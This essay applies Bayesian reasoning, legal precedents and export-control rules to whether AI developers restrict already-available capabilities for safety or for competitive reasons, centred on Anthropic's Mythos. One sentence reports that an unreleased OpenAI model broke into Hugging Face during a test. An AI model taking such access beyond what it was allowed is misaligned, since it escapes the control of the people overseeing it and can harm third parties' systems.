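A developer that cares about safety can have good reasons to restrict a capability that others already offer, so the restriction doesn't prove that the developer's safety motive is insincere. It could still make insincerity more probable. The fourth step of the critics' argument is that another motive is more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the conditions for this to be true.

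### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Its odds form compares two explanations, in this case a competitive motive and a safety motive:

odds after the restriction = odds before the restriction × likelihood ratio

Odds of three to one for competition mean that a competitive motive is three times as probable as a safety motive. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a competitive developer would impose the restriction, divided by the probability that a safety-minded developer would. In symbols, where C is the competitive motive, S the safety motive and R the restriction:

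P(C|R) / P(S|R) = P(C) / P(S) × P(R|C) / P(R|S)

The restriction is evidence of a competitive motive only if a competitive developer would have been more likely to impose it than a safety-minded one. Critics often argue only that a safety-minded developer would have been unlikely to impose it, and don't consider how likely a competitive developer would have been to do so. If both would impose it 10% of the time, the restriction doesn't change the odds that the motive was competitive.

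Suppose, using invented percentages, that a safety-minded developer restricts a matched capability 30% of the time and a competitively motivated developer does so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is two, so someone who began with even odds should now put them at two to one for a competitive motive, a probability of about 67%. People who already disagreed about the company will still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Someone who began at nine to one for safety should still favour safety by nine to two, while someone who began at four to one for competition should move to eight to one.

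These figures apply if the match is real. Suppose it is only 60% likely to be real, and the safety-minded developer restricts unmatched capabilities 90% of the time. The competitive developer restricts 60% of the time whether or not the match is real.

| Illustration | Safety-minded developer restricts | Competitive developer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| If the match is real (60% likely) | 30% | 60% |
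| If the match is not real (40% likely) | 90% | 60% |
| Overall | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 90% = 54% | 60% |

The ratio falls to 0.60/0.54, or about 1.1. Even odds become ten to nine for competition, or 53%, so the restriction is almost no evidence of motive. If the match were 90% likely to be real, the ratio would be about 1.7. At 50% the ratio would be one, and below that the restriction would be evidence of a safety motive.

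The calculation also assumes that the developer knows better than the critic whether the match is real, which is often reasonable because the developer can test both models. In this example, only a third (0.18/0.54) of the safety-minded developer's restrictions involve a real match, even though 60% of the capabilities are matched. A critic who thinks the developer might be honest should therefore take the restriction as some evidence that the rival's model isn't as good as it looks.

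### A match weakens both motives

A competitive developer also has less reason to restrict a capability that is available elsewhere. A sole supplier can keep its product scarce and charge more for it, but if rivals offer the same thing, customers a company turns away can buy from them.

Suppose a match reduces the probability of restricting a capability from 60% to 20% for a competitive developer and from 90% to 30% for a safety-motivated one. Because the match cuts both probabilities to a third, a restriction favours the safety motive by three to two whether or not the capability is matched. The critic therefore learns nothing more about the motive from knowing that the capability is matched.

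In general, a match counts against the safety motive only if it reduces a safety-minded developer's probability of restricting by a larger factor than it reduces a competitive developer's. In the first illustration, the competitive developer's probability didn't fall at all, an assumption that favors the critic.

The objection is weaker when customers may have no comparable model to switch to. In April 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a model similar to Claude Mythos Preview and would also offer it only to a small set of companies. A bank that Anthropic had turned away could not count on buying the equivalent from OpenAI. Similarly, if a company withholds a whole model because of its hacking skills, a customer who wanted it for legal work or chemistry may find nothing as good elsewhere, even if several other models can hack equally well.

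Some gains from a restriction also have little to do with keeping customers away from rivals. The critic's argument depends on how many of these gains remain when the capability is already available elsewhere.

### Gains that can survive a match

Publicity is the gain that critics mention most. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asked whether "most dangerous" had become a new way of signalling "most powerful". According to *Release tension* (2026), the board of an Asian bank called in its chief executive a few days after the Mythos announcement to explain how the bank could get access too. If models already available elsewhere match the restricted one, this kind of interest should eventually fall, but careful comparisons come out weeks after the announcement, and customers may not read them.

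A reputation for caution can remain useful even when several other companies sell equally capable models, because a cautious supplier may still appeal to a customer such as a bank. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits Anthropic's emphasis on safety with helping it win large business customers. However, a company has to be careful at least some of the time to keep such a reputation, so wanting one can lead it to adopt restrictions that actually reduce harm.

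**Protection against copying** remains a possible commercial motive if an open-weight model matches only the restricted model's dangerous capability, but not if it matches the restricted model at everything, because the developer then has nothing left to protect. A rival must collect many of a model's answers to distil it, which is harder if only vetted organisations can use the model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in a business newsletter, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as losing tens of billions of dollars on models that open-weight developers then distil and turn into cheap commodities.

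Selective deals let a developer choose its customers and set their terms. Commey's model of withholding mostly concerns social welfare, but Commey also lists how controlled access benefits the provider: it protects subscription revenue, makes users dependent, and provides usage data and control over products that others build on the model. The provider gets these benefits whether or not the restriction makes anyone safer. Openness can also be self-interested, since a company can publish a model to undercut a competitor's product or make its own technology the standard, while other people bear the harm from misuse. A critic who suspects a commercial purpose behind every restriction should be equally suspicious of releases.

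A restriction saves just as much **computing capacity** when rivals offer the same capability, because a model with fewer users needs fewer chips. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic could not have handled the demand for Mythos, and that the company's reliability problems made this more believable. Anthropic maintained that its motive was purely safety. According to Adepu, in *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*, OpenAI told investors that the cause was a lack of computing power, but OpenAI competes with Anthropic for those investors' money. In reply to a similar report, an Anthropic spokesperson said "Compute is not a constraint" (Axios, *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Anthropic has an interest in the answer too, and the spokesperson said this about three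 weeks after the restriction began, so it doesn't settle how much capacity the company had when it made the decision.

**Favour with a government** could also last after a competitor matches the restricted model, if officials reward companies that appear responsible. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that Anthropic gained much favour by restricting Mythos. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* describes how David Sacks, the White House adviser who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, compared the company unfavourably with OpenAI. Sacks wrote that GPT-5.5 might be the first cyber model "that defenders actually get to use".

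Governments can also make it hard to tell whose motive is behind a restriction. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told Anthropic it disagreed with the company's plan to add roughly 70 companies to the Mythos programme, for a total of about 120 organisations. After that, a critic could no longer treat the small number of users as purely Anthropic's choice.

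In June the government went further and forced Anthropic to suspend two models. *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, reports that the Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for future models. AEI considers this strong-arming. If a developer restricts its next model because of such an agreement, it may be neither especially worried about safety nor trying to beat its rivals.

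### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can also gain from a restriction by persuading a government to impose it on everybody. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, is the best-known account of how this happens. Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, had noticed that industries did not always oppose costly rules. Some even feared that economists would succeed in getting rid of the rules.

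Yandle's example was the law that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it shut their competitors for a day. Regulators were content because the law was easy to administer. The Baptists gave the public a respectable reason for the law, and they may have been sincere. Proof that bootleggers profited from Sunday closing would not show whether the Baptists believed what they preached.

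Yandle later called this a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, though economists and legal scholars had by then applied it to subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. It needs some adjustment for AI restrictions, because a Sunday closing law binds the bootleggers' competitors, whereas a developer that withholds its own model binds only itself. The developer gains as the bootleggers did only if its restriction helps bring about a rule for the whole industry.

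That hadn't happened with Mythos two months later. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing leading models before release. Hyperdimensional points out that the order also said nothing in the section on the programme authorised mandatory licensing. If anyone at Anthropic had hoped for a rule that would hold rivals back, the order didn't provide one, but that hope could still have been a motive for the restriction.

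The bootleggers and Baptists can also work for the same company, or be the same person. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. In such a company, safety and commercial reasons may together lead to a restriction that neither would have produced alone.

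Suppose withholding a model would cost a company $10 million in lost sales. Its leaders would give up $6 million to prevent the harm they expect, and they value the publicity from withholding it at $5 million. Neither reason is enough alone, but together they outweigh the cost, so the company withholds the model. A critic would be right that the company would have released the model if there had been no publicity to gain, but it would also have released the model if its leaders had thought it harmless. The company has both a sincere safety motive and a competitive motive, and neither can be singled out as the real one.

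Mixed motives are a problem for the odds calculation because it assumes that only one of its two explanations can be true, while in practice most companies have both motives. The critic could add "both" as a third explanation, but would then need to estimate how often a company with both motives restricts capabilities.

The phrase "another motive" in the fourth step causes a related problem because it groups several motives together. Suppose that, after considering the evidence, a critic puts the probability that safety was the main reason at 40%, publicity at 25%, a shortage of computing capacity at 20% and control at 15%. Another motive is then more likely than safety, at 60%, but safety is still the most likely single explanation. A critic who publicly accused the company of a marketing stunt would have a 75% chance of being wrong.

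### Capabilities that nobody else has

The test applies only to capabilities that are already available elsewhere, so a company that restricts a unique capability passes whatever its motive. In the first illustration, a safety-motivated developer restricted unmatched capabilities 90% of the time and a competitive one 60%, so the restriction counted as evidence of a safety motive. But a competitive developer has most to gain from scarcity when nobody else can supply the product. If it also restricts unmatched capabilities 90% of the time, the restriction is not evidence of either motive.

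Critics who rely on the test will therefore suspect companies whose rivals have caught up and clear the company with the largest lead. If they are worried about power, this is backwards, because a company has exclusive control of a capability only when no rival offers it, and customers, researchers and governments then all depend on its decision. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns against responding to Mythos with ever-tighter restrictions on access, and that objection applies whether or not another model can do the same thing.

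Some of the most capable models are never released, so there is no public restriction to examine. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased model, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. That may well be the whole explanation, but a company that wanted to keep its best tools for itself could say the same, and critics couldn't respond by pointing to an equivalent elsewhere.

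Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. They asked whether companies would publicly release models that could do much of the work of AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on circumstances such as the company's culture.

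Field and colleagues then counted the interview transcripts in which each reason came up.

| Reason to keep the models internal | Transcripts | Reason to release them | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing capacity | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and avoiding the spread of capabilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
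| | | Value of outside customers' uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

Competitive advantage came up twice as often as security, and the security category covers commercial concerns as well as safety. It includes the fear that competitors will distil a model or that the model will lose its value. Under this heading, Field and colleagues quote a participant who said that a company would withhold its largest model because releasing it was uneconomical and risked distillation.

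However, a critic can't use the figures of 12 and 6 as a likelihood ratio, because they show how many people mentioned a reason, not how often companies with that motive restrict. The participants were predicting what companies would do with future models, and most participants don't decide on releases. Field and colleagues didn't choose them at random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. One author alone defined the categories, so a second reader might have sorted the answers differently. The study is reasonable evidence that people in the field find commercial reasons for secrecy plausible, but weak evidence about any actual decision.

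The right-hand side of the table is a problem for the critics' argument. Financial pressure was the most common reason for expecting a release. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that holding a model back is expensive for companies that have to raise billions every year and show investors growing revenue. If commercial motives usually lead to release, a competitive developer may restrict far less than 60% of the time, which would make its restrictions weaker evidence of a competitive motive.

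Employees at the two leading American companies seem to share this view of commercial pressure. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Both have models far more powerful than those they sell, and many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They are debating whether to keep future models internal, and some want to stop training new ones. Researchers told Mills they feared executives would put profit over safety by releasing the models. Critics of Mythos, by contrast, had accused Anthropic of putting profit first by withholding a model.

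Keeping the most powerful models inside a few companies would be equally consistent with a safety, competitive or control motive, so outsiders could learn almost nothing about which one was behind the decision from the decision itself. Keeping the models internal might not even be safe, since an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers its own use of models.

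### Honest error and convenient belief

A developer may restrict a matched capability because it wrongly thinks that nobody else has it. In the first illustration, a safety-minded developer restricted matched capabilities 30% of the time. Suppose that half of such developers make this mistake and restrict the capability 90% of the time, as they would an unmatched one. The overall probability of restriction is then 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90%, or 60%. This is the same as the competitive developer's probability, so the restriction is no longer evidence for either motive. If only a fifth make the mistake, the probability is 42% and the odds for competition are about 1.4 to one.

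Developers can easily make this kind of mistake. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its August report that it was less confident about Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A company that can't measure its own model precisely will also struggle to measure its lead over another company's model, particularly one that was just released.

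Honest error is a less plausible explanation when someone's mistakes always benefit them. People can sincerely believe something because it suits them, without realizing it. Stratechery accuses Anthropic of this kind of self-serving belief rather than of lying. The essay argues that the company's safety justifications work because Anthropic's leaders really believe them, and calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that each resulting policy is also good for business. It compares Anthropic to Apple, which has long presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, and was often right that they were.

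One of Stratechery's examples is Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks. Anthropic promised not to train on the data. But the policy also covered business customers whose data Anthropic had promised not to keep, and records of real use are extremely valuable for improving a model. Stratechery suspects that Anthropic will eventually find a safety reason to train on them. It would be unfair to count this prediction against Anthropic before it comes true.

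A better example is the limit on helping people build cutting-edge AI. Anthropic first applied it without telling users, then switched to openly passing such requests to Opus 4.8. In a passage of the model's system card that Stratechery quotes, Anthropic said it didn't want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It also mentioned there that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so it wasn't a way of shutting out ordinary customers. Someone who believed rivals were careless would see no conflict between the safety reason and the ban on competing models, because slowing a rival would always seem to improve safety.

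A self-serving belief about safety counts as a sincere safety motive under the definition used here, because the developer would not have imposed the restriction without it. A critic who calls the stated reason a pretext is therefore wrong. But the public may be no better off than if the critic were right, because a developer whose beliefs follow its interests will impose the same restrictions as one that lies.

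Outsiders can sometimes distinguish such a belief from an honest mistake by looking at several decisions. If honest mistakes are as likely to cost the company money as to make it money, the chance that five in a row favour the company is one in 32. This test only works if critics count every mistake, including the ones that hurt the company, and they rarely look for those.

Observers can also watch how a developer responds to correction. A developer that made an honest mistake should change the restriction once someone shows it a fair comparison with what is already available elsewhere. If it keeps the restriction and gives a new reason each time the old one fails, it is probably defending the restriction regardless of the evidence.

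### Better evidence than availability

Several other observations would better distinguish a safety-minded developer from a competitive one than the existence of a matching capability elsewhere does, because their likelihood depends more on the developer's motive.

| What to look at | Likelier under a safety motive | Likelier under a private motive |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The developer gives up large sales and gets little attention for it | The restriction costs it little, or brings in customers |
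| Recipients | Access goes to whoever can protect the most people, including competitors | Access goes to customers the developer wants to win |
| Scope | It blocks the dangerous uses and little else | It also blocks uses that threaten the developer's sales |
| End date | Access widens when safeguards or patches are ready | Access widens when new chips arrive or customers start to leave |
| Internal records | The worry about harm appears before the decision | The worry first appears in drafts of the announcement |

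A restriction that costs a company money is useful evidence of a safety motive, because a company that doesn't believe in the danger has little reason to pay to prevent it. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A delay is expensive for OpenAI because it competes with Anthropic for customers. But according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI gave Axios the news first, so publicity offset at least some of that cost. A delay that the company never announced and that outsiders discovered only later would be stronger evidence.

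Anthropic's choice of who received Mythos is also evidence about its motive. It gave the model to Google, which makes competing models, and a company that wanted only to keep its lead would hardly give a competitor its best model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic also gave participants $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security. The credits are weaker evidence, because software companies also give away free use to attract customers who will pay later.

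A critic can combine several such observations by multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose the restriction of a matched capability has made the odds two to one in favor of a competitive motive. If the choice of recipients is three times as likely under a safety motive, that one observation outweighs the match, and the odds become three to two in favor of safety. If access then widens in the same week that new chips arrive, and that timing is twice as likely under a competitive motive, the odds become four to three in favor of competition.

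Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent once the motive is known. For example, three newspapers reporting a chip shortage count as one observation if they all spoke to the same people. Critics and defenders can also skew the odds by multiplying only the ratios that suit them, such as by counting the free credits but leaving out Google's access, or the reverse.

Internal records would usually be the best evidence, but outsiders rarely see them unless a court orders the company to hand them over. Developers could publish some relevant facts without revealing private discussions. Commey recommends recording who received access, how long they took to deploy protections, how often the provider refused legitimate security work and which substitutes existed at the time. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can distinguish a head start for defenders from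 "privileged access that never became protection".

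## How courts and export regulators treat restrictions on what is already available

Long before AI, governments restricted things that people could already get elsewhere, and those affected often complained to a court or a regulator. The resulting judgments and rules address much the same inference that critics of AI companies draw. Courts sometimes ask whether a restriction's stated purpose is genuine, while export regulators mainly ask whether the restriction works.

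### Secrets that were already out

Peter Wright worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1955 to 1976. He then wrote a memoir, *Spycatcher*, which accused MI5 of burglary, bugging and plotting against a prime minister. In the summer of 1986 the British government obtained temporary court orders that stopped two newspapers, the Observer and the Guardian, from printing his revelations. An American publisher brought out the book on July 14, 1987, and it immediately became a best-seller. British travellers carried copies home, and others ordered it by telephone. The government could have banned imports but thought a ban was unlikely to work. Two weeks after the American publication, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to keep the orders in force.

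In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights judged the periods before and after that decision separately. It accepted the orders for the first year by 14 votes to 10, but found unanimously that keeping them in place afterwards violated freedom of expression, mainly because the American edition had destroyed the secrecy they were meant to protect.

The European Court of Human Rights also noted that the government's reasons had changed. At first the government wanted to keep the information secret. Once that was impossible, its case underwent "a curious metamorphosis", a phrase the court borrowed from an English judge. The remaining aims were to protect MI5's efficiency and reputation by preserving outsiders' trust in the service and deterring other officers from writing memoirs. The court held that these aims were not enough to justify stopping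 newspapers from printing information that was already available, though it did not call them a pretext.

The government's later reasons weren't new, though the change of reasons might look like bad faith. In September 1985, almost two years before the American edition, the head of the civil service had sworn in writing that the book would damage the trust of friendly countries and tempt other officers to publish. The government had lost its best reason and fallen back on weaker ones it already had. Outsiders could tell that it hadn't invented them later only because the court had dated statements to compare, which critics of an AI company usually don't have.

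One judge, Pettiti, did suspect a hidden motive. He wrote in a partial dissent that the government seemed less concerned about confidentiality than afraid that the book would expose irregularities MI5 had committed for political ends. He also noted that earlier books and television programmes had already revealed some of the material, but that alone would not have pointed to a specific motive.

An American court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). That March, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The defendants argued that any diligent person could find the same information in public sources. Some of the facts had appeared in scattered places, though recognising which ones mattered had taken skill. Judge Robert Warren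 found that the article was more complete and accurate than anything in print, and that it contained vital concepts he could not find in public at all.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. He thought it could still help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get the bomb sooner. The defendants replied that other countries would build one eventually. Warren accepted that this might be true but thought the delay was valuable in itself. He also pointed out that only five countries had the bomb about 26 years after the first American test, although the information was supposedly easy to find. That was weaker evidence than he suggested, since a shortage of factories and scientists could explain the small number as well as secrecy could.

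In June the defendants had a better argument, because the government had mistakenly declassified two reports on bomb design, which then sat for several years on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin still refused to lift the order. Warren ruled that the mistaken release did not legally put the reports in the public domain, and he could not tell whether any foreign scientist or spy had read them. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles that the defendants cited as too vague and speculative.

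This definition of the public domain protects a government from its own clerical errors, but it is a poor way to judge harm. A spy who had copied the report could use it just as well if the library had released it by mistake. Likewise, anyone with a working copy of a stolen or leaked AI model can use it in place of a restricted one.

The government dropped the case after several newspapers published letters that revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The article came out in November 1979.

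The two cases can be reconciled because people in Britain could already buy the book that the newspapers wanted to quote in Spycatcher, whereas Warren didn't think anything public matched Morland's article. Warren also thought that wrongly restraining the magazine would be a far less serious mistake than wrongly allowing publication, because the restraint could be corrected later but a nuclear war could not be undone. A judge who reasons this way will demand a very close match with public material before calling a restriction pointless, and a developer worried about a catastrophe could reasonably do the same. But the argument is easy to abuse, because people can justify almost any restriction by imagining a big enough disaster.

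### Rules that leave similar harms alone

American free-speech law comes closer to the critics' test of motive. Lawyers call a rule underinclusive if it restricts one source of harm and leaves similar sources alone. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children. The state relied mainly on the work of a psychologist who had admitted that the games' effects were about the same as those of television violence, and that Bugs Bunny cartoons produced the same effects. California had no plans to restrict the cartoons. The law also let children have the games if a parent, aunt or uncle approved.

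The Court wrote that gaps like these raise "serious doubts" about whether a government really has the purpose it claims. A state that simply disliked video games would be more likely to restrict them alone than one that feared media violence, which would probably have restricted other violent media too.

Four years later, in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar*, the Court said that underinclusiveness can cast doubt on whether a government is pursuing its stated purpose. Its example was a Florida city that banned ritual animal sacrifice but allowed much other conduct that was just as bad for public health and animal welfare. Underinclusiveness can also show that a rule doesn't achieve its purpose, as when a state prohibited newspapers, but not electronic media, from naming young defendants. Legislators could have sincerely wanted to protect those children, but the rule did little for them if a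 radio station could broadcast their names.

A rival's AI model is evidence of the second kind. California could have regulated other media and chose not to, so its inaction was evidence about its purpose. An AI developer has no power over its rivals' models, so it has not chosen to leave them unrestricted, even though they may make its own restriction useless. The argument from *Brown* applies to a developer only if the developer leaves a similar danger unrestricted in something it controls.

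The argument applies much better to governments. When American officials forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, they had authority over OpenAI too. Anthropic replied that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, which was therefore relevant to the officials' purpose as well as to whether the order would work. The company did not accuse them of bad faith, and they could still have had a good reason to act against one company first.

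In *Williams-Yulee*, the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred candidates for judge from personally asking for campaign donations. Yulee, a candidate who had sent out a fundraising letter, objected that the rule let campaign committees ask for money and let candidates send thank-you notes to donors. The Court called underinclusiveness "a red flag" but said a state may deal with the most pressing part of a problem first. It found that Florida could reasonably think a request from the future judge was worse than one from a committee, and it saw no sign that the state's stated motive was a pretext.

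*Williams-Yulee and the Anomaly of Campaign Finance Law* (2017), an article in the Yale Law Journal, notes that many commentators thought the Court had watered down its strictest test. It also quotes Justice Alito's dissent, which called the rule "about as narrowly tailored as a burlap bag". A government can defend almost any selective rule by saying that it is starting with the worst part of the problem. This defense is more convincing if the government can explain why that part is worse, as Florida did.

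The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) went further in *TikTok v. Garland*, where it upheld a law that would effectively ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress feared that China could use the app to collect data on 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that China had "more effective and efficient means" of getting such data, which is the first step of the critics' argument. It also said the law's omission of other apps that could collect just as much data cast doubt on the government's stated purpose.

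The Court rejected both arguments. It deferred substantially to Congress's predictions, especially on national security, and the record showed that China had spent years gathering data on Americans. TikTok's size and its exposure to Chinese control were good reasons to single it out.

The Court also applied different standards of proof. It applied the strictest scrutiny to California's law because the law restricted speech based on its content, so uncertainty about the evidence counted against the state. It used a more lenient standard for TikTok, where uncertainty mostly counted against the company. People who argue about an AI company's motives rarely agree on who should get the benefit of the doubt, and who gets it can decide the argument before anyone looks at the evidence.

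*TikTok* also dealt with mixed motives. The government's second reason for the law was to stop China from secretly manipulating what Americans saw on the app, and TikTok argued that this reason tainted the whole law. The Court found that Congress would have passed the law for data protection alone, so it didn't decide how to treat mixed motives in general. It added that it was wary of "parsing Congress's motives" when the law had passed with strong support from both parties.

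This tests whether one reason would have been sufficient. The definition of a sincere safety motive used here requires the safety reason to have been necessary, so the two tests can give opposite results. If a company restricts a model only because safety and publicity together outweigh the drawbacks, safety was necessary but not sufficient. If either reason alone would have led to the same decision, safety was sufficient but not necessary. A critic who accuses a company of mixed motives should therefore say which test the company has failed.

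### Foreign availability

Export regulators have a formal procedure for claims that a restricted product is available elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs most export controls, calls this foreign availability. Its *§ 768.6 Criteria* requires evidence on four points:

1. The item is available in fact.
2. It comes from a source outside the United States.
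3. There is a sufficient quantity of it.
4. It is of comparable quality.

The evidence has to meet all four before the bureau can recommend a finding of foreign availability.

According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, an item is available in fact to a country that produces it or can get it from a third country. A quantity is sufficient if it is large enough "to render the control ineffective". Comparable quality depends on an item's function, its performance and anything else that matters to the purpose of the control. A foreign machine tool that is good enough for a car factory might therefore not be comparable if the control exists to keep other countries from making quieter submarines.

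These criteria leave out some aspects of substitution that matter for AI, such as the user's skill, because they mostly concern what a country can obtain, and a country can hire experts. But they do require critics to consider quantity, which is easy to overlook with software. Any number of people can copy a published model file, but the chips needed to run it are limited, and so is the capacity of a hosted service.

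A person who claims that foreign availability exists has to supply evidence, such as photographs or eyewitness statements, but doesn't have to prove the whole case alone. If the evidence is insufficient, the eCFR directs the Bureau of Industry and Security to look for more, and to open a full assessment once it has enough to think that foreign availability may exist. The bureau's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 768* warns that no single piece of evidence is usually enough to meet even one of the criteria. Most claims that an AI capability is available elsewhere would need considerably more work to meet these criteria, because they often rest on one benchmark or one company's experiment.

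If the bureau finds foreign availability, the control normally ends or the exporter gets its licence. In 1989, the Commerce Department lifted controls on a common class of personal computers because Soviet bloc countries could get them elsewhere, although the defence secretary objected. The President can still keep a control for national security reasons, but the government then has to negotiate with the other supplying countries to stop the supply. If that fails, the override expires after 18 months at most.

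This override is evidence against a strict version of the critics' argument, which assumes that nobody sincere would restrict what others already sell. The rules let a government do so while it tries to persuade the other suppliers to stop, but only until a deadline. A developer that hopes its rivals will follow its example has a similar reason to restrict, but usually sets itself no deadline.

### Encryption, satellite images and chips

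The encryption controls of the 1990s show how a government can avoid the foreign availability test. American companies could easily export ordinary software with 40-bit keys, but stronger products generally needed a licence. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student used about 120 computers to try enough of them to break a message from the exported version of the Netscape browser in eight days. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

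These products probably met all four criteria, but President Clinton had exempted encryption from the test in November 1996. He declared in his order that exports could harm national security even if comparable foreign products were available, and that the government could not debate the question in public or in court without revealing classified information. After that, exporters could not get the control lifted by proving that foreign products made it ineffective.

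The controls were also inconsistent. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a book containing encryption code but required a licence to export a disk with the same code. Anyone abroad could have typed in the code from the book. A federal judge nevertheless ruled for the government in 1996.

Officials argued that the controls might work because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak encryption in the standard American products left many foreign messages readable. The case for restricting an AI model to delay novices who won't look for a substitute is similar. But relying on defaults meant that the encryption controls worked best against people who had made no effort to hide anything, and worst against careful criminals and hostile states. The government largely gave up the controls in January 2000.

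A law Congress passed in 1996 bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. Regulators set the limit at two metres, meaning that each pixel covered a square two metres wide. A French satellite operator began selling images at about half a metre around 2012, but regulators did not relax the limit, to 0.4 metres, until 2020. For roughly eight years, American companies were therefore kept from selling images that the law was supposed to let them sell. A promise to lift a restriction once others catch up does little good unless someone checks regularly whether they have.

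The general licensing rules for American imaging satellites, also revised in 2020, handle this better. They divide satellites into three tiers. If foreign companies already sell substantially the same images, the operator faces few conditions. If only other American companies do, the government can impose somewhat more. A satellite that can do something new may face special conditions for up to three years. An AI developer could adopt much the same scheme for its models.

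The argument over AI chips is mostly about how many chips China can make itself and how good they are. The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. In May 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the controls a failure and said they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang had an interest in saying this because Nvidia wants to sell to China. The following month Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, could produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in defending the controls, but he also warned that China was catching up quickly.

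Both could be right. Suppose a country wants as much computing power as a million restricted chips would provide, and its own industry makes 200,000 chips that are each 60% as powerful. Those chips are equivalent to 120,000 restricted ones, or 12% of what the country wants, so the control still denies it up to 88%. A customer who needs only a few hundred chips, however, can buy a reasonable substitute at home. If production doubles every year, the domestic industry will supply about 96% of the original target after three years. A control can therefore be effective today but not for long, and it may have shortened that time by giving domestic companies a guaranteed market.

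Quality is also hard to judge by comparing individual chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei could link 384 of its weaker chips into a system with more computing power than Nvidia's best comparable system, which used 72, though Huawei's system needed about four times as much electricity. Whether the two are of comparable quality depends on how much the buyer cares about electricity costs, which may matter little to a government with a strategic interest in AI.

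In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. A regulator who applied only the four criteria would ask whether China could already get enough chips as good as the H200. The answer wouldn't explain why the government wanted a share of the revenue, since a payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to a foreign army. Someone investigating whether the controls' purpose was still national security would therefore find the government's share more relevant than the chips Huawei makes.

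### What carries over to a private developer

The table shows how differently these institutions approach a restriction.

| Who judges | The question | Who has to provide evidence | If the restriction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Do the remaining aims justify it? | The government | It violates a right |
| US Supreme Court, strictest test | Is it narrow, does it serve a compelling interest, and is that interest genuine? | The government | The law is invalid |
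| Export regulators | Does foreign supply make it ineffective? | The claimant first, then the regulator too | It normally ends |
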